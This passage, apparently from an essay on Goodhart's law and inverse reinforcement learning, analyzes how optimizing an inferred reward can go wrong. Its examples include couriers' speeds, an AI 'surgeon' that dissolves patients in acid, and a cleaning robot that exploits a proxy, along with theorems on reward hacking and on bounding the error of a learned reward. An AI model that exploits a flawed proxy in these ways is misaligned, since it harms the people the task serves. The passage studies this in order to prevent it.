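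The correlation between the proxy and the goal weakens among the highest-scoring options even when nothing is wrong, so this weakening alone is not evidence of a problem. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove that with normal distributions the correlation among selected options falls to zero as selection becomes stricter. The goal still keeps rising if it varies more than the error does, a case they call benign. In the example without the boundary, the correlation is 0.41 among draws with a proxy value above 2 and 0.33 among those above 3, while their average goal rises from 1.9 to 2.6. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish cases where further optimization is useless from those where it is harmful, and trace the difference to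 how common very large errors are.

### Whether the effect is only extrapolation

The extremal effect could be seen as just a new name for extrapolating beyond the data, a mistake statisticians have long warned against. Manheim and Garrabrant largely agree, since they compare the effect to out-of-sample prediction. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, classifies it as a special case of being wrong about the function that links an action to its result.

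Garrabrant responds to the objection by arguing that the optimization causes the extrapolation. The situation is unfamiliar because the proxy's value is large, and that value is large because someone is maximizing it. This can make a bad choice much more likely. Suppose an inferred reward is far too high for one unfamiliar plan in 100 and roughly right for the rest. Someone who picks an unfamiliar plan at random will pick the overrated one 1% of the time, while an optimizer will pick it every time if the error is large enough to rank it first.

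The failure does not even require leaving the data. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a language model has three possible outputs for a prompt:

| Share of outputs | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The correlation between reward and quality is 0.88, but the output with the highest reward is the worst of the three. An analyst could find this mistake in the existing data by checking the few outputs with the highest reward. The error may even be on common outputs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) analyzes an example with five possible outputs, whose average true reward is initially 0.31. One proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs. Picking the best of $n$ outputs by this proxy first raises the true reward to about 0.68, then lowers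 it toward 0.10 as $n$ grows. Another proxy most overrates an output that was already common. Optimizing it within a limited family of distributions lowers the true reward to 0.04 while the proxy reward reaches 0.87.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the regressional type isn't Goodhart's law. If average ability keeps rising with height, then height is no worse a measure of ability among very tall players than among shorter ones. This objection is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to the extremal type, and it sharpens the contrast between the two.

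Noise can also make further optimization harmful. *A Model of Goodhart's Law* (2024) defines an extremal effect as any stretch of optimization in which the direction that improves the proxy points more than 90 degrees away from the direction that improves the goal. In its example, a small neural network was trained on ten noisy data points, and its error on new data fell for the first ten passes through the training set, then rose as the network began to fit the noise. Most people would call this overfitting, and it involved no change of regime. Usage also varies between papers. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies "regressional" to correlations that degrade under optimization pressure, which is closer to the extremal type.

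Someone who knew about the edge of the disc could calculate the average goal at each proxy value and stop at 3.65, so a correct prior would account for both effects. The practical difference is that ordinary data supply the factor of 0.8 but contain almost no information about the edge.

An optimum can also fail for causal reasons, even when it stays within the observed range. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a planner who uses a good model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, and builds so many in one area that they slow the wind. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi argue in a 2025 workshop paper, *On the strength of goodhart's law*, that a system that learns without taking causal structure into account can end up optimizing a proxy that no longer tracks the goal. One of the three structures they distinguish is a confounding factor, a hidden cause that affects both the proxy and the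 goal. For example, couriers may choose a certain street because they like the company of other couriers there. The street is in every record, but if the reward credits the street itself, an optimizer may send one courier down it alone, without the company that made it attractive.

### Learning surgery from the results

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the Occam's razor paper, gives an example in which an AI has to learn to cure cancer from records of surgeons cutting out growths. Each operation has a score that roughly reflects how many cancerous cells remain. The AI can cut out growths with a scalpel, remove them more thoroughly with a laser, or dissolve the patient in acid. Copying the best surgeons is fairly safe, but the AI can't do much better than they did that way. The laser and the acid both score higher than any surgeon, and neither appears in the records, so the AI can't tell them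 apart by score or by unfamiliarity.

Armstrong suggests looking at the other features that accompany a good score. Patients whose operations succeeded would tend to live for years afterwards, thank the surgeon and pay more tax. They might also be more prone to dementia, because they live long enough to develop it. If the AI has to keep these features about as common as they were after successful operations, it can use the laser but not the acid.

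Preserving everything also has absurd results. The AI would avoid reducing the risk of dementia, make sure that patients felt some pain and prod them to thank the surgeon. Armstrong suggests asking people which features matter, starting with small changes and getting feedback on each. The approach is sensible, but it is a thought experiment. It also depends on someone having recorded the features that the acid would destroy, because without follow-up data the acid would still look like the best operation.

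The acid scores well because the score counts cancer cells and leaves out the patient's survival. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth uses a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell to analyze proxies that omit something people value. In this model, every feature takes resources to provide, and resources are limited. If the proxy rises with each feature it counts, maximizing it drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value, because any resources used for an omitted feature could have provided more of a counted one.

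In Neth's example, people value the sum of happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. Neither can be negative, and $2^x+2^y$ can be at most 20. The best outcome is $x=y=3.32$, worth 6.64. Suppose the world starts at $x=y=3$, worth 6, and an optimizer maximizes happiness alone. When $x$ reaches 4, $y$ can be at most 2, so the total is at most 6, the same as at the start. Raising $x$ from 4 to its maximum of 4.25 forces $y$ down to 0 and leaves a total of 4.25. A small gain in the proxy near its maximum can therefore cause a large loss in what people value.

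If the world had started at $x=y=2$, worth 4, the same optimization would have been a slight improvement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result shows that the loss can be arbitrarily large, but only if the omitted features can fall low enough, and sometimes they can't. Neth proposes a condition that guarantees a loss. Some omitted feature must be above its minimum today, and people must prefer today's situation to every achievable outcome in which that feature is at its minimum. An analyst can ask people about this without knowing the true reward. For the surgery, nobody would accept certain death in exchange for a reduction in cancer cells, however large. The theorem describes only the end point, so a brief optimization might still help.

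### Signs of trouble at the optimum

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, recommends monitoring examples with extreme reward as well as held-out accuracy, because high accuracy can coexist with systematic failure on a subgroup of prompts. The corresponding check for an inferred reward is whether its optimum contains any step with a higher reward than every demonstrated step. The analyst should compare single steps, after normalizing the reward, because a successful optimizer should achieve a high total. If demonstrated steps have rewards between −5 and 2, a policy that averages 1.9 per step may beat every demonstrator just by avoiding bad steps, but a policy that averages 6 must include steps with a higher reward than any demonstrated step.

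Such a reward warrants a closer look but doesn't prove an error. In the disc, raising the proxy from 3.2 to 3.65 would take it beyond anything in a typical sample of 1,000 and still raise the goal. A reward within the demonstrated range may still be unsafe, because people sometimes pass briefly through a state whose inferred reward is too high.

The analyst should also check whether the optimum takes any feature outside its observed range, as the mopeds did with speed. With many features, this can happen by chance. If the demonstrations contain 1,000 independent situations, each described by 100 unrelated features, another situation of the same kind has about an 18% chance of setting a new high or low on at least one feature. The share of held-out demonstration situations that do so gives a baseline. The optimum should cause concern if its share is much higher or if it takes a feature far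 outside the observed range.

Each feature can be within its demonstrated range even when the combination is new. Couriers may have ridden at 20 km/h on dry roads and at 10 km/h on ice, but never at 20 km/h on ice. A reward that adds separate terms for speed and road surface cannot represent the extra danger of combining them. Checking every combination is impractical because ten features with three levels each have 59,049 combinations, and 1,000 demonstrations can cover at most 1.7% of them. There are only 405 ways to pair a level of one feature with a level of another, so an analyst can check the pairs and ask someone who knows the task about the missing ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of language models, describes strong optimization as moving toward such thinly covered regions, where superficial features dominate the score.

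Another useful test is to fit several rewards of different forms, keep those that predict held-out demonstrations about equally well, and compare their predicted gains at the optimum. A large disagreement means the demonstrations don't determine the value there. The line and the parabola fitted to the couriers' speeds disagree by more than enough at 60 km/h to have revealed the problem, although their disagreement understates it because both are too high there.

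The comparison is good at exposing model insufficiency, because different simplifications tend to diverge outside the data, but it can completely miss a change of regime. If an analyst fitted a straight line and a parabola to 1,000 ordinary draws from the disc, the two would typically differ by only about 0.3 at a proxy value of 5, and both would be about 4 too high. To find a boundary like that, the analyst needs information from outside the demonstrations, such as traffic laws or the load a machine is built to carry.

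## Choosing assumptions that bound the error

Two groups of couriers could agree about the value of every speed a bicycle can reach but disagree about 60 km/h. One group values it at −20, like the couriers in the example so far, and the other at 46.8, as the straight line predicts. Their bicycle trips look the same, so any forecast based only on those trips is the same for both groups. The true values are 66.8 apart, so the forecast is off by at least 33.4 for one of the groups.

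The same argument works in general. Let $U$ be a set of states and actions that people could not reach or did not know about. Take the true reward $R$ and make a second reward $R'$ by adding some number $b$ to the reward everywhere in $U$. None of the policies that people were choosing among enters $U$, so they all have zero occupancy there, and

$$J_{R'}(\pi)=J_R(\pi)\quad\text{for every policy }\pi\text{ that people considered and could follow.}$$

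Perfect rationality, noisy rationality and any other choice model that depends only on these returns predict the same behavior for both rewards. Any record $D$ of demonstrations, however long, therefore has the same probability under both, $P(D\mid R')=P(D\mid R)$. But the true return of a policy that spends a share $u$ of its discounted time in $U$ differs by $bu/(1-\gamma)$ between the two rewards. Any prediction of that return is wrong by at least half this difference under one of them. Since $b$ can be any number, the error has no upper bound when $u>0$.

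Demonstrations alone therefore cannot bound the error at an optimum that enters such states. The argument does not apply to options that people knew about and declined, because a choice model lets the analyst use their refusals as evidence. It also does not apply if the optimum stays out of $U$, although the analyst still needs a choice model to infer from good fit that the error in the reward is small.

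*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that in much of the earlier work, researchers chose among the rewards that fit people's behavior by preferring some explanations over others. Such a preference is an assumption about people's values, and an analyst who needs a bound on the error has to choose an assumption and defend it.

### Limiting how fast value can change

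The mildest assumption is that similar options have similar values. Suppose the value of riding changes by at most $L$ for each km/h. If $x_0$ is the recorded speed nearest to an untried speed $x$, then

$$V(x_0)-L\,|x-x_0|\;\le\;V(x)\;\le\;V(x_0)+L\,|x-x_0|.$$

With $L=3$, the value at 25 km/h lies within 17 ± 15 and the value at 60 km/h within 17 ± 120. Each range contains the true value (19.2 and −20, respectively) because the true slope stays between −3 and 3 at speeds up to 60 km/h. But the second range, from −103 to 137, is too wide to help decide whether to buy mopeds.

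The same reasoning bounds the error of an inferred reward. If the true reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and the inferred one by at most $\hat L$, the error in an unfamiliar state is at most the error in the nearest familiar state plus $(L+\hat L)$ times the distance between the two states.

A limit on how fast the slope changes can guarantee that an untried speed is better than 20 km/h, whereas a limit on the slope alone cannot, because the lowest value it allows only falls with distance from the tried speeds. Suppose the slope changes by at most 0.14 for each km/h, which is true here. The values at 15 and 20 km/h then imply that the slope at 20 is at least 0.31, and that riding at 22 km/h is worth at least 0.3 more than riding at 20. The analyst can guarantee this small gain without knowing the formula.

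An analyst can use the records to refute a slope limit but not to confirm one. The steepest average slope between recorded speeds is 0.82. Using that as the limit would give a range of −16 to 50 at 60 km/h, which just misses the true value of −20. A sudden drop in value, such as a legal speed limit might cause, would exceed any slope limit, so the analyst should ask someone who knows the laws and the equipment whether there are such thresholds. Outside simple cases like speed, such as the robot packing art supplies, the analyst also has to choose a measure of distance.

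### Knowing what the value depends on

Knowledge of the right features gives much tighter bounds. Suppose the analyst knows that the value is some multiple of $x$ (the benefit of speed) plus some multiple of $x^3$ (the danger), and fits the two multiples from the values at 10 and 20 km/h. Solving the two equations gives a weighted sum of the two fitted values:

$$\hat V(x)=w_{10}\,\hat V(10)+w_{20}\,\hat V(20),\qquad w_{20}=\frac{x^3-100x}{6000},\quad w_{10}=\frac{x}{10}-2w_{20}.$$

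At 30 km/h the weights are −5 and 4. If each fitted value is off by up to 0.2, the prediction is off by up to (5 + 4) × 0.2 = 1.8. At 60 km/h the weights are −64 and 35, so the error can reach 19.8. Under the slope limit of 3, the errors at those speeds can reach 30 and 120.

An optimizer would do even better than you would expect from these numbers. With errors of up to 0.2 in the two values, the fitted curve always peaks between 27 and 35 km/h, so the optimizer loses at most 0.8 compared with the best speed.

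The bound no longer holds if the features are wrong. Suppose the analyst believes that danger grows with the square of speed and fits a multiple of $x$ plus a multiple of $x^2$ to the exact values at 10 and 20. The optimizer then picks 48 km/h, where the fitted curve predicts a value of 26 but the true value is 6.5, half of what the couriers get on bicycles. The analyst could not detect the mistake from the remaining record, because at 15 km/h the wrong curve predicts 13.6 and the true value is 13.75, a difference smaller than the measurement error of 0.2.

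One reliable value at 40 km/h would settle the question, because the cubic curve predicts 16 there and the quadratic curve predicts 25. Research on how injuries increase with speed could also help, if couriers care about danger roughly in proportion to injuries.

### Matching the demonstrators instead of beating them

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a guarantee that requires the features but not their weights. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)$. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. Let $\mu(\pi)$ be the list of discounted totals of each feature that a policy collects. The policy's return is then $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$, so

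$$|J_R(\pi)-J_R(\pi_D)|=|w\cdot(\mu(\pi)-\mu(\pi_D))|\le\lVert\mu(\pi)-\mu(\pi_D)\rVert,$$

where the double bars stand for ordinary distance. If a policy's feature totals are within 0.1 of the demonstrators' totals, its true return is also within 0.1 of theirs, whatever the weights are.

Their algorithm looks for such a policy in rounds. In each round, it finds the weights under which the demonstrators beat every policy found so far by the largest margin, then adds the optimal policy for those weights to its collection. It stops when no weights give the demonstrators a margin above some tolerance $\epsilon$. A person can then pick an acceptable policy from the collection. Alternatively, a computer can choose one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities set so that the mixture's feature totals are within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrators'.

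Abbeel and Ng prove that the algorithm stops after a limited number of rounds and calculate how many demonstrations are enough. With 10 features and $\gamma=0.9$, about 12,000 recorded trajectories guarantee with 95% probability that the mixture's reward per step is at most 0.1 below the demonstrators'. If the true reward is not exactly a weighted sum of the features, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest difference between the two in any state.

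The guarantee can hold even where the coverage ratio is infinite. Suppose the couriers split their time equally between 10, 15 and 20 km/h. Their average speed is 15 and the average of its cube is 4,125. A moped rider who spends 0.4% of the time at 60 km/h, which no bicycle reaches, and the rest at 14.8 km/h matches both averages. If the reward depends only on these two averages, the moped rider's behavior is also worth 13.5. Otherwise, its value may differ.

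The algorithm computes the optimum of an inferred reward in every round, but the guarantee doesn't apply to any particular one of these optima. Abbeel and Ng note that the algorithm may never recover the true reward. The final mixture is safe because it resembles the demonstrators, whereas an optimizer departs from their behavior wherever that raises the score. Riding at a steady 60 km/h gives an average speed of 60 and an average cubed speed of 216,000, so the loss can be very large even when the guarantee holds.

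More recent theory makes the same comparison. In adversarial imitation learning, the learner minimizes its shortfall from the demonstrators under whichever reward in a class $\mathcal{R}$ makes it look worst:

$$\min_\pi\,\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\,\big[J_r(\pi_D)-J_r(\pi)\big].$$

In *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025) calculate how much data a learner needs to perform nearly as well as the demonstrators, assuming the true reward is in the class. The learner needs fewer demonstrations when the experts' returns vary little, and about four times as many to halve the allowed shortfall. It can also practice in the environment without seeing rewards. According to their lower bounds, practice helps it learn how the environment responds, but information about the reward has to come from the demonstrations. However much data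 the learner has, a small shortfall means only that it does nearly as well as the demonstrators.

A little more knowledge makes it possible to beat the demonstrators. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) cites a proof by Syed and Schapire that knowing which features are good and which are bad can be enough. For the couriers, speed is good and its cube is bad. A steady 16 km/h has a higher average speed than the recorded mix of speeds (16 compared with 15) and a lower average cube (4,096 compared with 4,125), so it is better whatever the sizes of the weights. Its true value is 14.5, compared with 13.5 for the recorded mix, but this is still well short of the 20 available at 30 km/h.

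### Averaging over plausible rewards

An analyst who wants a bound on regret at the optimum can consider every reward that remains plausible and ask how badly the optimum would do under each. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this with Bayes' rule. They start with a prior over rewards and combine it with the Boltzmann choice model to get the posterior,

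$$P(R\mid D)\propto P(D\mid R)\,P(R).$$

A computer draws many rewards from the posterior. For each one, it calculates how much return the policy being evaluated loses compared with the best policy for that reward. It then sorts the losses and reports a high percentile. With 1,000 independent draws, an analyst who wants to bound the 95th percentile with 95% confidence reports the 961st smallest loss. The 950th is the usual estimate of that percentile, and the extra 11 places allow for sampling error.

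The method works for any policy, including the optimum of an inferred reward, and it does not require perfect demonstrators. In tests on grid navigation and simulated driving, Brown and Niekum's bounds were tighter and more accurate than a bound based on the largest gap in any feature total. Their bounds also required several orders of magnitude fewer demonstrations than earlier high-confidence bounds. Brown and Niekum suggest that a hospital robot that has learned to lift patients out of bed could keep asking for demonstrations until its bound was low enough.

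More demonstrations will not help if the uncertainty is about states that people cannot reach. For the two rewards $R$ and $R'$ that predict the same behavior, $P(D\mid R)$ and $P(D\mid R')$ cancel, and

$$\frac{P(R'\mid D)}{P(R\mid D)}=\frac{P(R')}{P(R)}.$$

If two rewards explain the demonstrations equally well, the data leave the odds between them unchanged. Suppose a policy passes up a familiar option worth 0.5 for one that no demonstrator could reach, and the prior for the unreachable option's value is uniform between −1 and 1, independently of everything else. There is a 5% chance that its value is below −0.9, so the 95% bound on the loss is 1.4. If the prior is instead uniform between −10 and 10, the bound is 9.5, even though the data are the same. Brown and Niekum use a uniform prior throughout and leave the effect of other priors to future work.

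The bound also depends on $c$, Brown and Niekum's name for the reliability $\beta$ in the choice model. A wrong value would normally change only the reward's scale, but they require the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1, so it changes the features' relative weights instead. Suppose two options differ by one unit of a single feature and people choose the one with more of it 75% of the time. The log of the odds is 1.1, so the feature's weight is about $1.1/c$. With $c=2$ the weight is 0.55, which leaves 0.45 for a second feature that never varied between people's options. With $c=10$ the weights are 0.11 and 0.89. A policy that changes the second feature by one unit could therefore lose about twice as much reward as with $c=2$, and we cannot tell from people's choices whether that feature is good or bad.

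The 95% confidence covers only the randomness of the draws, not errors in the prior or the choice model. An analyst can repeat the calculation with several defensible priors and values of $c$, and should not rely on the bound if it changes a lot.

### Observing the same values in other circumstances

People in one place may routinely reach states that people elsewhere cannot. If couriers in another city already ride mopeds, their choices could supply the missing evidence about high speeds, as long as both groups have the same values.

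In theory, observing optimal behavior across different tasks can remove nearly all the ambiguity about the reward. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) considers tasks that can have different environments and add their own known rewards, such as a bonus. Two reward functions over states lead to the same optimal behavior in every such task only if they differ by a constant.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that behavior in two suitably different environments, or under two discount factors, typically determines the reward up to a constant. A second discount factor helps because it can expose potential shaping, which is guaranteed to leave behavior unchanged only under the discount factor used to define it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, if actions can affect what happens next,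 some rewards that produce identical behavior under one discount factor have different optimal policies under another.

The 2021 result also provides a check, because for two suitable environments, either exactly one reward (up to a constant) explains both groups' behavior or none does. If none does, the groups have different values or the choice model is wrong. Finding one is weaker evidence that the groups share values. People who mind speed less are more likely to take jobs on mopeds, and the analyst could mistake their tolerance for a feature of riding at 60 km/h. The result also assumes the groups' policies are known, and small errors in estimating them can matter a lot when the two environments are nearly alike.

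### Limiting the error in every state

If the inferred reward is never off by more than $e$ in any state, regret is at most $2e/(1-\gamma)$, as the comparison of occupancies showed. Brown, Goo and Niekum use a similar argument to find when a learned policy must beat the demonstrators. In their theorem the inferred reward is a weighted sum of features, as in Abbeel and Ng's method, and the learned policy $\pi$ is better than the demonstrators if

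$$\underbrace{J_R(\pi^\star)-J_R(\pi_D)}_{\text{demonstrators' shortfall}}\;>\;\underbrace{\max_i\,|\mu_i(\pi^\star)-\mu_i(\pi)|}_{\text{largest gap in a feature total}}+\frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

The learned policy $\pi$ can fall short of the truly best policy $\pi^\star$ by at most the right-hand side, so it beats any demonstrators who fall short by more. When $\pi$ is exactly the optimum of the inferred reward, the bound does not need the feature gap, because $\pi$ scores at least as high as $\pi^\star$ on that reward. With $e=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the optimum then beats any demonstrators who fall short of $\pi^\star$ by more than 0.2 per step.

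For the couriers, we can treat each ride as a single choice, so the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ drops out. Their average value is 13.5, which is 6.5 below the best available. With a top speed of 30 km/h, the curve with the right features is off by at most 1.8, and since 2 × 1.8 = 3.6 is less than 6.5, the optimum must improve on their behavior. The condition is sufficient but far from necessary, because with a top speed of 60 km/h the error can reach 19.8 and the theorem no longer guarantees an improvement, yet the optimizer would lose less than 0.8.

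It is also hard to apply, because the analyst knows neither how far the demonstrators fall short nor a limit $e$ that holds in states with no data. When the demonstrators are skilled, only a small error is allowed.

Brown, Goo and Niekum use the theorem as a reason to reduce the reward's error, and they prove that standard inverse reinforcement learning can leave that error large. In some environments, an expert's behavior is optimal under both the true and the inferred reward, yet two other policies score equally under the inferred reward while their true returns are far apart. Ranking the two policies would distinguish them. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each randomly chosen comparison can halve the set of possible weights, so seven comparisons would eliminate 99% of it. They acknowledge that drawing comparisons at random is infeasible in practice.

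D-REX produces rankings without asking people to rank anything. It trains a policy to copy the demonstrators, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the copy's actions, and learns a reward that scores the less noisy runs higher. On simulated robots and Atari games, policies trained on this reward significantly outperformed the demonstrators. The noisy runs provide examples of what to avoid, including some data on states the demonstrators stayed out of. But random mistakes rarely lead to skilled behavior that nobody has demonstrated, so the improvement still depended on the reward extrapolating correctly.

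### Proxies that are safe for every policy

An imperfect inferred reward would still be safe if a policy with a higher score never had a lower true return. Skalse, Howe and colleagues call such a proxy "unhackable" in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They prove that when all policies are allowed and the true reward does not give every policy the same score, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same score.

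Return is a weighted sum of occupancies, so each reward corresponds to a direction in the space of occupancies, and a policy's return rises as its occupancy moves in that direction. Unless the proxy and true rewards have the same direction, some small change in occupancy raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. When every policy is available, some pair of policies differs by such a change. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy doesn't help, because that set still allows small changes in every direction.

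In their cleaning robot example, a homeowner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot can only choose a fixed set of rooms to clean, the proxy is unhackable. It becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random. Cleaning just the attic half the time then scores higher on the proxy than cleaning just the kitchen (0.5 versus 0), but its true reward is lower (0.5 versus 1).

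With a finite list of policies, imperfect but unhackable proxies usually exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the 2022 theorem on this point by adding the condition that the policies' occupancies do not all lie on one line. For example, if there are only two policies and one scores higher under the true reward, a proxy can only keep that order, reverse it or score them equally.

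Laidlaw and colleagues consider the definition of unhackability clearly too restrictive, and Skalse, Howe and colleagues agree that it is arguably too strict. It counts every reversal, however small, even when an optimizer would be unlikely to find the better policy. An inferred reward that is off by at most 0.001 everywhere is almost certainly hackable, but with $\gamma=0.9$ the resulting regret is at most 0.02. The theorem rules out a guarantee that optimization never does harm, but it is compatible with the bounds on the size of the harm. A limit on the angle between the two directions gives another way to control the harm when deciding how far to optimize.

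### A limit that applies to every learner

A lower bound from September 2026 shows that, in the worst case, a cleverer algorithm could do little to replace these assumptions, even with direct ratings. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) study a learner with $N$ records, each with a situation, an action and a noisy rating of that action between 0 and $M$. The learner chooses from a class of $|\mathcal{F}|$ possible rewards, the best of which has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the recorded behavior.

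Let $C$ measure how rarely the records contain the actions that a policy would take. For a policy that always takes one action in each situation, it equals the $1+\chi^2$ in Tang and colleagues' coefficient, as long as the mix of situations stays the same. If the records contain the policy's choice 10% of the time in every situation, $C=10$. When $\varepsilon$ is small enough and $N$ large enough, every learner faces some case in which its average regret is at least

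$$\frac{1}{48}\left(\sqrt{C\varepsilon}+M\sqrt{\frac{C\log_2|\mathcal{F}|}{N}}\right).$$

Collecting more records of the same kind reduces only the part of the error bound that contains $N$. In the worst-case construction, the recorded behavior rarely takes one of two actions. In many situations, that action is slightly better or slightly worse than the other, in a way that no reward in the class can represent. There are so many of these situations that the learner sees too little of each to tell whether the action is better or worse there.

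The part of the lower bound that remains with unlimited records is small, only 0.0007 when $C=10$, $M=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.0001$. The matching upper bound is 0.06 if a learned reward has a root-mean-square error of 0.01 and every action it might recommend appears about equally rarely in the records. But both bounds roughly double when $C$ quadruples, so in general no algorithm can avoid the effect of poor coverage.

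The lower bound does not show that the regret would persist in a fixed environment, because the number of situations grows with the number of records. It also does not carry over directly to demonstrations, because the recorded behavior in the construction is the same whatever the true reward is, while people's choices depend on what they value. On the other hand, demonstrations contain no ratings.

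Lee and colleagues note that their result leaves a way to limit the regret. In their construction, the part of the regret that more records cannot reduce is about the size of the reward's largest error in any one situation, with no extra factor for coverage. An analyst who could justify a limit on the error in every situation would not also need good coverage, but that limit cannot come from the records.

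Each assumption in the table could be false, and none of the checks can prove it true:

| Assumption | Bound | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| The value of riding changes by at most 3 per km/h | ±15 at 25 km/h, ±120 at 60 km/h | Look for steeper changes in the records, and for laws or physical limits that could cause a sudden drop |
| The value is a multiple of $x$ plus a multiple of $x^3$, with errors of up to 0.2 at 10 and 20 km/h | ±1.8 at 30 km/h, ±19.8 at 60 km/h | Get one reliable value at a higher speed |
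| The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the policy matches the demonstrators' totals | Return close to the demonstrators', but no bound for the optimum | Ask people to compare outcomes with equal features that differ in other ways |
| The prior and the choice model are right | Regret at the optimum, at a chosen probability | Repeat the calculation with other priors and other values of $c$ |
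| People in two suitable environments have the same values | The reward, up to a constant | See whether one reward explains both groups' behavior |
| The reward is off by at most $e$ in every state | Regret of at most $2e/(1-\gamma)$ | Ask people about states that the optimum visits and the demonstrators did not |

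## Testing the reward on the behavior it produces

An analyst can collect new evidence instead of relying on assumptions alone. Once an optimizer has produced a policy, people can watch what it does and say how much they like it. If the delivery company had a few couriers ride mopeds at 60 km/h on a closed track, it would get evidence in an afternoon about riding at that speed that its bicycle records can't provide.

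The test has six steps:

1. Freeze the inferred reward.
2. Train a new policy on it from scratch.
3. Run that policy in a simulator, or in a trial whose effects are reversible, and record a random sample of runs.
4. Have people judge the recorded runs.
5. Use their judgments to repair the reward.
6. Start again with the repaired reward, and judge a fresh sample of runs.

The first two steps are easy to skip because many methods train a reward and a policy side by side. The reward keeps changing in response to the policy, so the policy's good behavior may depend on the whole series of rewards it trained on. The final reward alone may not reproduce that behavior, as happened with the two learned rewards in Gleave and colleagues' maze. McKinney and colleagues point out that this may not matter to someone who needs only a passable policy for the training environment, since they can keep the policy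 and discard the reward. It matters a great deal to someone who plans to give the reward to a stronger optimizer.

### What 1,000 judged runs can establish

Suppose that judges score each run from 0 to 1. Let $\bar X$ be the average score of $n$ independent runs, and $\mu$ the average that the policy would get over an unlimited number of runs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, limits how far apart the two are likely to be:

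$$P\big(|\bar X-\mu|\ge t\big)\le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

With $n=1{,}000$, the right-hand side equals 0.05 when $t=\sqrt{\ln(40)/2000}\approx 0.043$. If the sample averages 0.80, the policy's long-run average is between 0.757 and 0.843 with 95% confidence. The inequality holds however the scores are distributed, so its margin is often wider than necessary. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, the usual normal approximation would give a margin of 0.012.

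The formula does not include the number of states or the coverage ratio, because a sample of the policy's own runs visits each state about as often as the policy does and so gives every error the right weight. The analyst can calculate the policy's inferred return, on the same 0-to-1 scale, from as many unjudged runs as they like. If the judges are right, subtracting the judges' average score from this return gives the overestimation at the present optimum to within 0.043.

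Judging 1,000 demonstrations in the same way estimates the difference between the two averages to within 0.061. If the optimum scores 0.07 higher than the demonstrators, we can therefore be 95% confident that it is better than they are. The test does not bound regret, because nobody has judged the truly best policy.

The test result applies to the trained policy, which is only the best one the optimizer found. A different optimizer, or the same one run for longer, may find another policy that scores higher under the same reward. After a good result, the safest policy to deploy is the one that was tested.

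### Why each repair needs its own sample

Suppose the moped trial shows that the true value of riding at 60 km/h is −20. The analyst adds this point to the three bicycle speeds and fits a parabola to all four. The new curve peaks at 26 km/h, where the true value is 19.5. Adding one judgment at the original curve's peak therefore reduces the regret from 40 to 0.5.

Suppose the analyst keeps the straight line and corrects it only at 60 km/h. If the company considers only whole-number speeds, the optimizer next picks 59 km/h, which is worth −17. With one such correction per round, the optimizer would take 31 rounds to reach 30 km/h, the best speed.

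Both repaired rewards agree perfectly with the judgment at 60 km/h because the analyst fitted them to it. To find out which repair worked, the company has to run each reward's new optimum and judge the resulting behavior. The old sample is now another set of demonstrations that the reward fits well, and the new optimum may lie outside it. A fresh sample also avoids the optimizer's curse.

More rounds give chance more opportunities to mislead. With a 5% risk of error in each of 20 rounds, at least one of the 20 intervals would probably be wrong. The chance of any error is at most the sum of the separate chances, so the analyst can allow each round a risk of 0.25%. The margin becomes

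$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.0025)}{2000}}\approx 0.058,$$

and with 95% confidence all 20 intervals are right at once. The analyst can then stop after any of the 20 rounds, or pick the policy from the best one, without invalidating the result. An analyst who cannot say in advance how many rounds there will be can allow round $k$ a risk of $0.05/(k(k+1))$, since these risks never add up to more than 5%. The margin is then 0.047 in the first round and 0.070 in the twentieth.

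The wider margin is a small price. The 20,000 judgments are the real expense.

### Disasters that an average hides

Suppose one run in 2,000 ends in a fatal crash. Even if the crash lowers that run's score from 1 to 0, it lowers the average by only 0.0005, which is far too small to notice with a margin of 0.043. A sample of 1,000 runs also has a 61% chance of containing no crash.

If the sample contains no crashes, the analyst can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 0.3% of runs end in a crash. A company with 1,000 rides a day could still have almost three crashes a day.

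The scale is also a problem. If a death is 1,000 times as bad as a late delivery, and a perfect ride scores 1 and a death scores 0, then a late delivery should score 0.999. Measuring an average to within 0.001 takes about 1.8 million runs. Judges would probably give a late delivery about 0.3, and a death would then lower the average only slightly more than a late delivery would.

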